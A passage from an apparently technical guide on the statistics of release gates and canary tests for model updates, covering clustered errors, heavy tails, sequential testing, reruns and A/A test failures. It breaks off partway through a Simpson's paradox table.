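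The bootstrap's main drawback is computing time. Deng, Knoblich and Lu found it about 20 times slower than their own method for the 95th percentile of a metric, although they hadn't optimised either. With only 100 users, the bootstrap was also less accurate. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time for normally distributed data and 86% for skewed data. The bucketed jackknife is a variant that needs less computation. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) prefers it to the delta method because one procedure covers averages, ratios and percentiles. The gate divides users at random into buckets, recalculates the metric with each bucket left out in turn, and derives the standard error from how much the results vary.

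Response times need similar care, because gates often check a high percentile and one user's requests may all be slow for the same reason. Deng, Knoblich and Lu first find a confidence interval for the percentile's rank. With 10,000 independent requests, the 95% interval for the 95th percentile runs from about the 94.6th to the 95.4th percentile of the measured times. If clustering by user makes the variance 2.8 times as large, the interval widens to 94.3–95.7. The gate then uses the response times at those two ranks as the limits of the confidence interval.

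*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes seven-day live tests of updates to the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta assigns users at random, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm. It uses user-level totals to calculate two metrics, the average share of days on which a user was active and total engagement divided by the number of active users. For the percentage change, it uses Fieller's method, an older and more complicated way to calculate a confidence interval for a ratio. In simulations by Deng, Knoblich and Lu, the delta method was about as accurate once there were 200 observations, but none of the simulated data had heavy tails.

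### When the user is the wrong unit

A business customer may insist that all its employees get the same model, so the lab assigns the whole organisation to one arm. The gate should then calculate its standard errors at the level of organisations, not individual users.

Deng, Lu and Litz demonstrate this effect in a simulation of pupils' heights. When they sampled 200 pupils from a whole district of 20 schools, their 95% intervals were correct 95% of the time. When all 200 pupils came from two randomly chosen schools, the intervals were correct only 75% of the time, because the schools had different proportions of boys and girls. A canary released to two large customers has the same weakness, and sampling more employees at those customers would not remove it.

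Some users instead appear in both arms. This happened in Skype's mobile app, which fetched its assignment from the server every hour when it could and sometimes delayed applying it. Deng, Lu and Litz analysed 120 real A/A tests of the app, each with more than a million users. A 5% test that treated calls as independent rejected 10 times for call duration and 19 times for dropped calls, when about 6 rejections were expected for each. Chance could explain the 10 rejections but not the 19. The delta method, which assumes that every user stays in one arm, rejected only twice for each metric. It was probably too cautious, because the effects of a user's habits on the two arms partly cancel out.

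The general formula handles both situations. For each user, the gate divides the excess failures in each arm by that arm's total conversations, then subtracts the baseline result from the candidate result. The standard error of the difference between the arms is the square root of the sum of the squares of these per-user values. On the Skype data, this formula gave six rejections for call duration and five for dropped calls.

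After full release, the lab needs a similar correction when it compares this week with last week. Many of the same people use the product in both weeks, so the two averages are correlated. Ignoring a positive correlation overstates the standard error of the difference, and the gate misses regressions. Deng, Knoblich and Lu estimate the correlation from all users, including those who appeared in only one week, because people who appear in both tend to be more active. No such correction can distinguish a worse model from a change in what users ask for.

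### Facebook's tests on ads, search and feeds

The chatbot example has one source of correlation, but real data often have two. People click on some ads more than others, so two views of the same ad are correlated even when different people see it. Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, used Facebook data to find out which correlations a test has to allow for.

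They randomly divided users into 100 segments and paired the segments for 50 A/A tests. They repeated this ten times for each of three datasets, giving 500 tests per dataset. Each test compared click-through rates using four versions of the bootstrap, which resampled single observations, users, items (such as ads), or both users and items. The table describes one segment of each dataset.

| Data | Users | Average distinct items per user | Observations from the same user | Observations of the same item |
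|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | 4,515,816 | 5.3 | 18.5 | 6,625.9 |
| Search results | 908,339 | 4.7 | 35.5 | 543.6 |
| News Feed stories | 545,218 | 5.3 | 20.3 | 1,333.0 |

The last two columns are averages over observations, like the 16.4 in the chatbot example. The variance depends on these averages, which grow as an experiment runs longer.

Treating observations as independent worked very badly on all three datasets. For search, after two weeks of data, it would reject identical arms nearly 50% of the time. The earlier formula implies that the estimated standard error was only about a third of its true size. The error also grew with time, so a lab that extends a canary to get a more reliable verdict can get more false rejections. Resampling only items often gave too many false rejections as well. Resampling users gave accurate false rejection rates on all three datasets, and resampling both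 users and items rejected less often than the nominal 5%.

The test could ignore items, even though a typical ad view shared its ad with thousands of others, because each ad appeared about equally often in both arms. A popular ad therefore raised both click-through rates by about the same amount and had little effect on the difference between them.

### Changes that only average to zero

That cancellation depends on the two arms being identical. Bakshy and Eckles distinguish two kinds of "no effect". Under the sharp null hypothesis, the change does not affect which items any user sees or how they respond to each one. Under a non-sharp null hypothesis, the change helps with some items and harms others, but the average effect is zero. An A/A test covers only the sharp null, while an equally good model with different weights almost always falls under the non-sharp null.

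For example, many users talk to the same popular Meta AI characters, so each character is an item. In an A/A test, a character's popularity cancels out. But a new model might play one popular character better and another worse, so a character's effect can differ between the arms, and that difference affects thousands of conversations at once.

Bakshy and Eckles simulated this with about 2,500 users and 200 ads, using variances similar to those in Facebook's ad data. They varied the correlation between an ad's appeal in the two arms. At a correlation of 1, as in an A/A test, resampling users gave about the right error rate. At 0.75, with moderate variation between ads, the nominal 95% interval contained the true average effect only 87.5% of the time. A gate that had passed its A/A tests would then reject an equally good change 12.5% of the time instead of 5%. Resampling both users and ads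 gave slightly conservative intervals even in extreme cases.

The researchers also tried to measure what happens when the two arms show different ads, but they withdrew those results after finding an error in their software. Their variance formula still implies that such an imbalance adds noise.

As with fixed benchmark questions, whether the extra rejections are false depends on what the lab wants to measure. A model that is worse with this month's popular characters is worse for this month's users. If the lab wants to judge the model on characters in general, it should resample characters as well as users and accept wider intervals.

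Assigning single requests to arms creates a similar problem. Many canaries do this because splitting requests is easier than keeping each user in one arm. In simulations by Deng, Lu and Litz, treating page views as independent was correct in an A/A test that assigned page views individually, with 4.9% false rejections. They then simulated a change that helped some users and harmed others, with an average effect of zero. The false-rejection rate rose to 12% when the effect varied half as much between users as the metric did, and to 25% when it varied as much as the metric. The effects of most model updates probably vary less than that, and the error shrinks quickly as the variation does. A gate that splits requests should still use the general formula from Deng, Lu and Litz, because it kept the rate at 5–6% in all three cases and needs little extra computing.

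### Heavy-tailed metrics and small canaries

Even with correct units, heavy-tailed metrics such as tokens or cost per user can cause problems. Most users generate little, and a few generate enormous amounts. Automated traffic can make the tail longer. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker found a robot that had clicked 600,000 times in a month while posing as an ordinary browser. The usual tests assume that the measured difference divided by its standard error follows a normal curve, but with heavy tails this assumption may hold only when the sample is very large.

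In *𝑡-Testing the Waters*, Jeunen (2025) checked this assumption for 50 types of event in a consumer app, such as opening the app or renewing a subscription. For each type, he split about two million users into equal halves 5,000 times and tested whether the p-values were uniform. Most types passed, but several failed clearly even with a million users in each half. Rare events failed more often, but neither rarity nor skewness (a measure of how lopsided a distribution is) reliably predicted which types would fail, so a lab has to test each metric on its own data.

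Unequal arms make matters worse because, as explained earlier, the smaller arm's average tends to look too low. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Normality*, derive the size of this effect. Let N be the total number of users, q the share in the canary, and γ the skewness of the metric. For identical arms, their result implies that a one-sided 5% test for a low candidate average rejects at a rate of about

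5% + 11% × γ(1 − 2q) / √(Nq(1 − q)).

A test for a high average has the same error with the opposite sign. In a 50/50 split, 1 − 2q is zero, so the error disappears. For a metric with a skewness of 15 and a million users, a 90/10 split gives 5.4% false rejections for a low average and 4.6% for a high one. A 99/1 split gives 6.6% and 3.4%. The relative error is larger at stricter thresholds. By the same approximation, a 0.1% check for a low average would reject about 0.27% of the time with a 99/1 split.

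A skewness of 15 is realistic. Gong and colleagues measured 14.9 for the number of videos that users published on a large platform, and 5.1 for the time they spent streaming live. They calculated that a reliable test could need hundreds of millions of users for some other metrics, such as virtual gifts received.

The number of users in the canary matters most. With a 99/1 split and a skewness of 15, keeping the rate of false rejections for a low average below 6% takes about 2.65 million users, including 26,500 in the canary. Adding baseline users hardly reduces the number needed in the canary.

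A two-sided test can reject identical arms at close to the intended rate even when most of the false rejections are in one direction. Gong and colleagues drew two arms from the same distribution of live-streaming times, with 2,000 users in one and 200 in the other. A two-sided 5% test rejected 6.4% of the time. The smaller arm looked significantly lower in 5.4% of tests and significantly higher in only 1.0%, when each figure should have been 2.5%. An A/A test should therefore record which arm looked worse.

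The easiest remedy is to compare the canary with a control group of the same size instead of with all the remaining traffic. The separate baseline group that CloudKitchens uses to cancel start-up effects could serve as this control. With a 1% canary, the smaller control group makes the standard error about 41% larger, so the gate needs roughly twice as many canary users for the same power. Equal group sizes are not always enough, since some metrics still failed in Jeunen's equal-sized groups.

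Gong and colleagues propose adjusting the p-value for the measured skewness and kurtosis. In the live-streaming example, this changed one rate from 5.4% to 3.5% and the other from 1.0% to 2.2%. The adjustment keeps all the baseline data, but estimates of skewness and kurtosis are unreliable in small samples.

Heavy tails can also make a test reject too rarely. In *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026), 0.01% of users accounted for most of the variance in spending. In A/A tests, the results followed the normal curve well only when the experiment included at least half of all traffic. The paper reports few false positives but almost no power at 5–10% of traffic, and concludes that any significant result is highly trustworthy.

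That conclusion does not follow for a release gate. If 90% of updates are sound, and a check rejects 1% of identical models and 2% of worse ones, then about 82% of its rejections are false, by the earlier formula for false rollbacks. A lab would do better to replace such a metric with one that a few users can't dominate, such as the share of users whose cost exceeds a fixed limit.

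## Repeated looks, early stopping and reruns

Even with correct standard errors, a gate has its intended false-rejection rate only if it tests the data once. Many live gates test a canary every few minutes and roll it back at the first significant drop, a practice statisticians call optional stopping. An identical model then has to pass every test to avoid being rejected.

### How often repeated looks reject an identical model

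Suppose a gate compares two identical arms at equally spaced points during a canary and stops as soon as a two-sided p-value falls below 5%. The chance that it stops grows with the number of looks.

| Looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false result | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% |

*Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* lists the false positive rates for ten or more looks. They are lower than for independent tests (40% for ten) because each look reuses the data from earlier ones. A one-sided 5% test has slightly lower rates, about 8%, 13% and 17% after two, five and ten looks. A gate that checks every five minutes for a day looks 288 times, which raises the two-sided rate to about 45%.

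If the gate checks often, running the canary for longer makes it more likely to reject an identical model. The difference between the arms, measured in standard errors, keeps drifting up and down as new data outweigh the old. Each doubling of the data therefore gives the gate roughly an 8% chance of rejecting an identical model that it has not yet rejected. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that a gate which never stops checking will eventually reject every identical model.

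*How Not To Run an A/B Test* (Miller, 2010) gives a false positive rate of 26.1% for a test repeated after each of 150 observations, when the true conversion rate is 50%. For normally distributed data, the rate would be about 40%. The difference is probably because yes-or-no outcomes can't reach significance in the first few observations. Results for the exact binomial test, which works like McNemar's, fit this explanation, with a rate of 23% after 100 looks, compared with 37% for normally distributed data. A gate that repeats the exact McNemar test as flips arrive therefore has some protection, but would still reject identical models far too often.

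Netflix's older canary system had this problem because it used tests designed for a single look, and developers ran them repeatedly to catch faults early. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 pairs of identical data streams and tested each after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000. Two standard 5% tests rejected 64 and 57 of the 100 pairs.

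An A/A test reveals this problem only if it checks the results on the same schedule as the gate. If the lab splits a log of traffic and calculates one p-value at the end of each split, the p-values will look uniform. The lab should instead replay each split in time order and count a rejection if any check would have stopped the canary.

### Planned looks during a ramp

Many labs release a candidate in stages and check it at the end of each stage. A group-sequential test uses a stricter threshold at each of these planned looks than a single test would, so that the total chance of a false rejection across all looks is 5%.

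**Pocock's boundary** uses the same p-value threshold at every look. For five equally spaced looks, the threshold is about 1.6%. Bonferroni would set it at 1%, which is stricter than necessary because the looks share data. For ten looks, the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives a threshold of 1.07%.

**The O'Brien–Fleming boundary** is very strict at first and close to an ordinary test at the end. With five looks, the difference must exceed 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 standard errors in turn.

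In the earlier canary example, the baseline fails 10% of requests, and each stage now adds 1,000 requests to each arm. Pocock's boundary stops the canary if the candidate has 32 more failures than the baseline after the first stage, rising to 72 after the fifth. The O'Brien–Fleming limit is 61 extra failures at every stage. If the candidate's true failure rate is 15%, Pocock's boundary detects the regression in the first stage about 88% of the time, and O'Brien–Fleming about 22%. But O'Brien–Fleming is better at detecting small regressions by the final stage. To keep 80% power, it needs a maximum sample only about 3% larger than a single test does, compared with 23% for Pocock.

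Both boundaries assume equally spaced looks, while a ramp from 1% to 5% to 25% of traffic collects most of its data in the later stages. **Alpha spending** allows for this. The lab chooses a function that limits how much of the false-rejection rate the gate may have used by the time a given share of the planned data has arrived. With a quadratic function and a 5% total, the limit is 5% × t², where t is that share. After a tenth of the data, the gate may have used 0.05%, and after half, 1.25%. Software then calculates the threshold for each look from the unspent amount and the overlap with earlier looks. The lab can add or skip looks as long as the results don't influence that choice. (Changing the traffic split between stages can also distort the comparison itself, which no boundary corrects.)

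### Tests that allow any number of looks

A gate that reads a live stream of errors may check thousands of times, too many for group-sequential software to handle. Johari and colleagues recommend the mixture sequential probability ratio test, or mSPRT, for this case. Let D be the measured difference between the arms, V its squared standard error, and τ the typical size of the differences that the lab wants to detect. At every look, the gate calculates

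Λ = √(V / (V + τ²)) × exp(τ²D² / (2V(V + τ²))).

Λ is a likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the data if the true difference comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, divided by their probability if the difference is exactly zero. For a false-positive rate of α, the gate stops when Λ reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% rate.

This threshold works because, for identical models, Λ behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays only fair games. The gambler's average wealth stays at 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. The always-valid p-value is the smallest value of 1/Λ so far, or 1 if Λ has never exceeded 1. Anyone can act on it at any time without raising the false-positive rate above α.

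Suppose the lab sets τ to 2 percentage points. After 1,000 requests in each arm, the baseline has failed 100 and the candidate 130, so D is 3 points. With the standard error of 1.34 points from the earlier example, V is 1.8. An ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of 2.5% and would stop the canary. The mSPRT gives

Λ = √(1.8 / 5.8) × exp(4 × 9 / (2 × 1.8 × 5.8)) = 0.557 × 5.61 ≈ 3.1.

The always-valid p-value is 1/3.1, or 0.32, so the canary continues. If the gap is still 3 points after 2,000 requests in each arm, V halves to 0.9, Λ rises to 25, and the gate blocks the candidate.

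This test is two-sided, so a gate that acts only when the candidate looks worse uses about half of the 5%. The choice of τ isn't critical. In simulations by Johari and colleagues, a tenfold error in τ² lengthened the average test by less than 10%. The formula relies on a normal approximation, so the gate should wait for a few dozen failures before its first look.

Bonferroni also works with always-valid p-values. A gate with 20 checks and a 2% budget would give each check 0.1% and block when any Λ reaches 1,000.

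### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, one for each look, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true difference. In the example, an ordinary 95% interval is D ± 2.6 points after 1,000 requests per arm and D ± 1.2 points after 5,000. The confidence sequence from the mSPRT is wider, at D ± 4.3 points after 1,000 requests and D ± 1.8 points after 5,000.

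Confidence sequences also let a gate pass a candidate early. The gate can end the canary and release the model as soon as the interval excludes every loss larger than the non-inferiority margin. If it did this with ordinary intervals, repeated looks would raise the miss rate, just as they raise the false-rejection rate.

Netflix's canary gate uses confidence sequences for a metric's whole distribution instead of only its average, because an update can leave the average delay before a video starts unchanged while making the longest delays much worse. In one canary, the gate detected longer delays after about 65 seconds, at a 1% threshold. The 75th percentile had risen by between 51 and 635 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several types of device, and the gate detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the older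 single-look approach would have taken at least 30 minutes in both cases.

Netflix's method rejected no identical pairs in the simulation where the standard tests rejected 64 and 57. But with 1,000 observations, its confidence band is about twice as wide as a single-look band, and narrowing it to the same width would take roughly four times as much data. The extra width hardly matters when a bug stops playback altogether, but it makes small losses of quality harder to detect.

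### What the protection costs

The table shows how many more failures than the baseline a candidate can have before each rule stops the example canary. The last column gives the chance that a rule flags an identical model in either direction over the five looks.

| Rule | 1,000 requests per arm | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | Flags an identical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test at each look | 26 | 37 | 46 | 53 | 59 | 14% |
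| Pocock | 32 | 46 | 56 | 65 | 72 | 5% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 5% |
| mSPRT | 43 | 58 | 71 | 81 | 91 | under 1% |

With only five looks, the mSPRT wastes most of its allowance, because its threshold also covers all the looks that the gate never takes.

Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* reports a larger comparison, based on 100,000 simulated experiments per setting. Each experiment had 500 users in each arm, a one-sided 5% test and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A single test at the end would detect this effect about 94% of the time.

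| Method | False positives, 14 looks | Power, 14 looks | Power, 56 looks | Power, a look after every pair of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-sequential, quadratic spending | 5% | 90% | 89% | not practical |
| mSPRT, tuned to the true effect | 1% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Bonferroni | 2% | 75% | 62% | 40% |

The group-sequential test clearly performs best if the lab can predict the final sample size. When the experiment ran well past its planned size, false positives rose to 7–8%. When it fell short, power dropped to 71–83%, depending on the spending function. Spotify also tested a simpler correction proposed by Statsig, which still gave 6–7% false positives.

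Johari and colleagues compared the mSPRT with single-look tests on more than 40,000 customer experiments. The mSPRT sometimes needed two to three times as much data as a single-look test planned for exactly the effect the experiment later found. But nobody knows that effect in advance, and when the planned effect was wrong by 30–50%, the mSPRT was usually faster.

A canary probably needs both kinds of test. Crashes and failed requests arrive in a stream, and the gate has to catch large increases within minutes, so an always-valid test suits them. Measures of answer quality usually change less and arrive more slowly, so a group-sequential test at the end of each stage suits them better. The two tests have to share the gate's false-rejection budget. Similarly, Spotify's platform tests product experiments for harm throughout, but the company's *Lesson 2* recommends judging success only at the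 end.

Standard sequential tests can give too many false positives on metrics that keep growing for each user, according to Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)*. Total conversations since the canary began is one such metric. One way to avoid the problem is to measure every user over the same period, such as their first day in the canary.

### Monitors that never stop

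Monitoring after full release has no planned end. An always-valid test could keep the lifetime false-rejection rate below 5%, but it averages over the whole history, so evidence of a fault that begins on day 300 has to outweigh 299 days of normal results. A useful monitor has to give less weight to old data, so it will eventually raise a false alarm. The lab should therefore set its limit on false alarms at this stage as an average time between them.

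If each check is independent and has probability a of raising a false alarm, the average gap between false alarms is 1/a checks. To average one false alarm a year, a monitor that checks hourly needs a = 1/8,760, or about 0.011%, so it should alarm only when the metric drops by at least 3.7 standard errors. If it watches 20 independent metrics, the threshold for each rises to 4.4 standard errors. Even at an average of one false alarm a year, the chance of at least one in any given year is 63%.

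Such strict thresholds make a monitor slow to notice small, lasting regressions. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from day to day. Let xₜ be the drop on day t, measured in standard errors. The monitor keeps a running total

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 5. While nothing is wrong, the total usually stays near zero, and false alarms come about 930 days apart. A lasting drop of one standard error triggers an alarm after about 10 days on average. A simple daily threshold with the same false-alarm rate would take about 52 days.

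These figures assume that daily results are independent and normally distributed. Weekly cycles and changes in what users ask for break those assumptions, so the lab should replay the monitor on months of traffic from an unchanged model and count the alarms. Several alarms within a few days may come from one chance fluctuation and should count as a single false alarm.

### Optimizely's redesign

Optimizely's early product showed customers the results of ordinary tests as data arrived and declared a winner when a variation crossed the threshold. Customers stopped their experiments at that point. Johari and colleagues show a dashboard from an unnamed commercial platform on which an A/A test crosses the 95% line. Noronha, in *Product Experimentation Pitfalls, Post #3*, writes that Optimizely spent years trying to teach its customers statistics, then gave up and replaced the method. Statisticians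 from Stanford helped build the new system, Stats Engine, which launched in January 2015. It combines the mSPRT with control of the false discovery rate, so customers can watch their results without causing extra false positives.

Noronha also describes a test from early in his career, in which his team tried four versions of a search page and measured 25 metrics. A data scientist had told them not to look at the results for three weeks, but they looked after four days, saw alarming results and stopped the test. Engineers and designers then spent two weeks searching for causes that did not exist. Noronha blames both the early look and the 100 comparisons. The comparisons were probably the main cause of the false alarm, because a single look has the same 5% error rate per comparison on day four as on day 21. On either day, the team should have expected about five false results.

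### LaunchDarkly's notice about A/A experiments

LaunchDarkly, which sells a platform for controlling and testing software features, warns in a support notice that A/A experiments using its Bayesian analysis may end after a few days and declare a winner. It attributes this to short run times and to Bayesian tests being "more sensitive and prone to false positives". It advises customers to switch to frequentist analysis, which uses p-values, and to run the experiment for at least a week.

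A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each possible difference is before the experiment, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) explains that with a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible, the posterior probability that arm B is better equals one minus the one-sided p-value. Stopping when this probability reaches 95% is therefore the same as stopping when the one-sided p-value falls to 5%, so calling Bayesian tests more sensitive is misleading.

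If either arm can win at 95%, the rule amounts to a two-sided test at 10%. It declares a winner in 10% of A/A experiments if the customer looks once, and in about 30% if the customer looks daily for a week. A two-sided 5% test with the same daily looks would still declare a winner about 17% of the time. LaunchDarkly's advice helps, but most of the remaining excess comes from looking repeatedly. Running for a full week brings the rate down to 5% only if the customer waits until the end to judge the result. A prior concentrated near zero would lower these rates but would not guarantee an upper limit on them.

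Using Bayesian methods doesn't limit how often a gate with repeated looks rejects identical models. Miller's essay recommends these methods on the grounds that an experimenter can stop at any time and draw valid conclusions. The posterior does remain a correct update of the prior whenever the experiment stops. If real candidates differ from their baselines in the way the prior assumes, a gate that blocks at a 95% probability of harm will be right in at least 95% of its rejections, however often the results are checked. But that guarantee is an average over differences of many sizes, and a smooth prior gives zero probability to two models being exactly equal, so the guarantee doesn't cover identical models.

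Some Bayesian rules do limit the false-positive rate. The Bayes factor compares the probability of the data under "some difference" and under "no difference", and with a normal prior it equals Λ in the mSPRT. A gate that stops when the Bayes factor reaches 20 has a false-positive rate of at most 5% under any number of looks. Spotify lists eight commercial platforms with a Bayesian mode, including LaunchDarkly and Optimizely, and knows of none that offers this rule.

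Another Bayesian rule stops the test when the expected loss from choosing the version that looks better becomes very small. With a flat prior, it picks the new version about half the time when the two are identical. Schultzberg and Frånberg show that this rule makes sense only if releasing a useless change has almost no downside. A release gate built on it would reject about half of identical models.

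### Rerunning a failed gate

The opposite habit is to rerun a gate after a failure and release the model if it then passes. Suppose each run rejects 5% of identical models and catches 80% of a certain kind of regression, and the runs are independent.

| Policy | False-rejection rate | Regressions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Block after one failure | 5% | 80% |
| Block after two failures in a row | 0.25% | 64% |
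| Block after three failures in a row | 0.01% | 51% |
| Block after five failures in a row | under 0.001% | 33% |
| After a failure, rerun once and test both runs together at 5% | 2% | 80% |

With three attempts, false rejections almost disappear, but the gate misses nearly half of these regressions. With unlimited attempts, every candidate passes eventually.

This policy also wastes data because one lucky pass overrides any number of clear failures. If the gate combined all three runs in one test with the same 0.01% false-rejection rate, it would catch about 74% of the regressions instead of 51%.

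The last row of the table shows a better way to use a rerun. The gate reruns only candidates that fail the first time, and blocks them if the combined data also show a significant drop. This lowers false rejections from 5% to 2% and reduces detection by only about half a percentage point. Tightening the threshold of a single run to 2% would instead lower detection to 67%, as in the earlier budget example. Reruns also add little computation, because only 5% of sound candidates need one.

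These figures assume that the noise in each run is independent. A rerun on the same benchmark questions repeats the data noise, so an equally good model that failed because the questions happened to suit it badly will probably fail again. Three failures would then happen much more than 0.01% of the time. Where possible, a rerun should use new questions, and a repeated canary should use new users.

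A lab should write its rerun policy into the gate before it sees any results, so that reruns happen automatically under that policy and not at the discretion of an engineer who wants to ship. The lab can reasonably discard a run in which a server crashed or a grader returned nothing, as long as the rule for discarding ignores the scores. The gate should log every attempt and count resubmissions of an unchanged model as reruns. The A/A test also has to include the reruns.

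## When two identical arms are not treated alike

An A/A test can fail even when the gate's statistics are correct if something other than the model differs between the arms. Recalculating the standard error doesn't help, and collecting more data makes the gate more likely to reject the identical model. Suppose a serving fault adds half a percentage point to the canary's failure rate in the earlier example, where the baseline fails 10% of requests. With 1,000 requests per arm, a one-sided 5% test rejects the identical model about 10% of the time. With 100,000 per arm, it rejects the model 98% of the time.

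When two identical arms are treated differently, the same arm usually keeps losing. By contrast, a standard error that is too small, like the one behind Microsoft's 30% rejection rate, makes both arms lose about equally often. Most published cases come from websites, and few labs have described anything comparable, so most parallels to language models are inferences.

### A cache that favours the larger arm

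Web servers keep recently requested pages in a cache to return them quickly. Microsoft (2009) reports that several of its products failed A/A tests when they joined its experiment platform, and gives a shared cache as one cause. When the cache is full, it drops the page requested least recently. If one arm receives 90% of traffic and the other 10%, more of the larger arm's pages stay in the cache, which makes that arm faster.

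*Online Experiments* describes the same fault in a real comparison. The two arms cached the same pages under different labels, so neither could use the other's copies. The smaller arm found far fewer pages in the cache, and many performance metrics fell. The team solved this with a "dummy" control, a second group that ran the old version with the same share of traffic as the new version.

A 99/1 canary of a language model could have a larger gap (this is an inference). Model providers cache prompts too, and Anthropic explains that its cache drops a prompt after a period of inactivity. Suppose a customer's app sends the same long instructions about once a minute, at random times and for many different users, and the cache keeps them for five minutes after each use. If an arm receives a share s of this traffic, a request finds the instructions in that arm's cache with probability

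1 − e^(−5s).

The cache hit rate is 99% for the baseline and 5% for the canary. An identical model would look slow and expensive in the canary, although the difference would disappear after full release. A control group with 1% of traffic and its own cache would also have a 5% hit rate. If the control group could read the main baseline's cache entries, it would be as fast as the baseline, and the comparison would still be unfair.

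### Redirects, servers and configuration

Some websites load the old page for everyone and then redirect users in the new arm to a different address. The redirect takes time, so the new arm looks slower even if the pages are identical. Redirects can also lose users. In one Microsoft experiment, the control site sent visitors from outside the United States to an international site with a separate logging system, so those visitors were missing from the results. Choosing the arm on the server before any page loads avoids the redirect, and redirecting both arms at least makes the delay equal.

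A language-model canary presumably has this problem if the main gateway forwards the canary's requests to a second cluster. Users would wait longer for the first word of an answer, but the rest would arrive at normal speed. Requests to both arms should pass through the same number of steps.

*Online Experiments* also warns against running one arm on the existing servers and the other on a separate fleet, because the machines may differ in hardware, network, software patches or crash rate. For language models, different hardware can also change the answers. If the lab can't assign machines to the arms at random, it can run the comparison twice and swap the fleets in between. Let m be the effect of the model and f the effect of the fleet. The two measured differences are

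D₁ = m + f and D₂ = m − f,

so half their sum estimates the model's effect and half their difference estimates the fleet's. In an A/A test m is zero, and D₁ and D₂ should have opposite signs if the fleet is at fault.

Arms that start out identical can also become different during a test. In one Microsoft experiment, the new version appeared to be 2% better, but an hourly chart showed that the gap had widened during one seven-hour period. An editorial error had made the two sites differ during those hours, and the improvement disappeared when the analysts excluded that period. A lab could cause the same problem by applying an urgent fix to the baseline's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) but not to the canary's. Recording every configuration change and charting the difference by hour would make such a fault easy to find.

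### Staff, partners and robots

A small configuration error in one Bing experiment sent all of Microsoft's internal traffic to the control. Another experiment, on the MSN home page, always assigned visitors who saw a partner-branded version to the control. According to *Online Experiments*, an imbalance of just 1% between the arms can easily change the measured effect by 5%, for example if the extra users are six times as active as the rest. The remedy is to exclude from both arms anyone the system did not assign at random.

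Staff traffic can be misleading for a language-model product, as Anthropic's account of its Claude Code faults in spring 2026 shows. One fault affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. After that, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, so the model seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Many staff were using a different build from the public one, and an experiment running only on internal servers made the fault harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build. Although this was not an A/A failure, a gate that keeps staff in one arm would compare two groups that differ in both software and habits.

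Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker wrote in 2010 that robots produced 15–30% of page views on large search engines and portals. Microsoft charted the hourly difference in clicks between two identical arms and traced its spikes to individual robots. A random split can put such a robot in either arm, so the robot alone adds noise rather than a consistent bias. Bias arises when the arms record robots differently. In one experiment, the control counted ad clicks through redirects, while the new version used JavaScript, which runs in the browser. Some robots don't run JavaScript, so the click rates were not comparable. Tracking both arms in the same way fixes this.

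The likely equivalent for a language model is a customer's script that resends failed requests. If the script sends the same request five times during a short outage, the outage counts as five failures. A gate can avoid this by counting the original request and its retries as one. Removing all automated traffic is riskier, because software agents are often paying customers whose work the model has to support.

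### Effects left over from earlier canaries

Many platforms divide users into fixed groups called buckets and reuse them across experiments. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment that produced significant changes in metrics unrelated to the feature it was testing. When the team repeated the experiment on a larger sample, many of the effects disappeared. Users in the original buckets were still affected by an earlier experiment, a problem known as carryover.

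To see how long carryover lasts, the researchers compared two sets of buckets for seven days with no change, ran an experiment on them for 47 days, then switched it off and kept measuring. The difference in sessions per user took about three weeks to fade. In another case, a bug gave one group a very bad experience, and three months later those users still had not fully returned to their earlier behaviour.

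The solution is to reassign users for every experiment by changing the seed of the hash function that sorts them into buckets. People affected by an earlier test then make up about the same proportion of each arm. Bing's system could not easily do this for one experiment at a time, because many experiments shared the same buckets. Kohavi and colleagues therefore add a second level of assignment, which reshuffles only the users in one experiment. With this method, experiments can no longer share a control group.

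Carryover would be most harmful after a justified rollback. Suppose the same 1% of accounts receives every canary. A bad candidate drives some of those users away, the gate rolls it back, and the lab tests a repaired model on the same accounts a week later. Usage is still low, so the gate rejects the repaired model too. Saved memories or long conversations written by the earlier candidate could also affect the next one's answers. No lab seems to have published such a case. Random splits of logged traffic would miss the problem because they create new groups each time. A live A/A test on the accounts that normally receive canaries could detect it.

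### How a ramp can reverse a result

If a lab combines the results from all stages of a ramp, the candidate can look worse overall even though it was better in every stage. This is called Simpson's paradox. In a simplified example from Microsoft with a million users a day, the new version receives 1% of traffic on Friday and 50% on Saturday.

| | Friday (99/1) | Saturday (50/50) | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
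| **Old version** | 20,000 of 990,000 (2.02%) | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.00%) | 25,000 of 1,490,000 (1.68%) |
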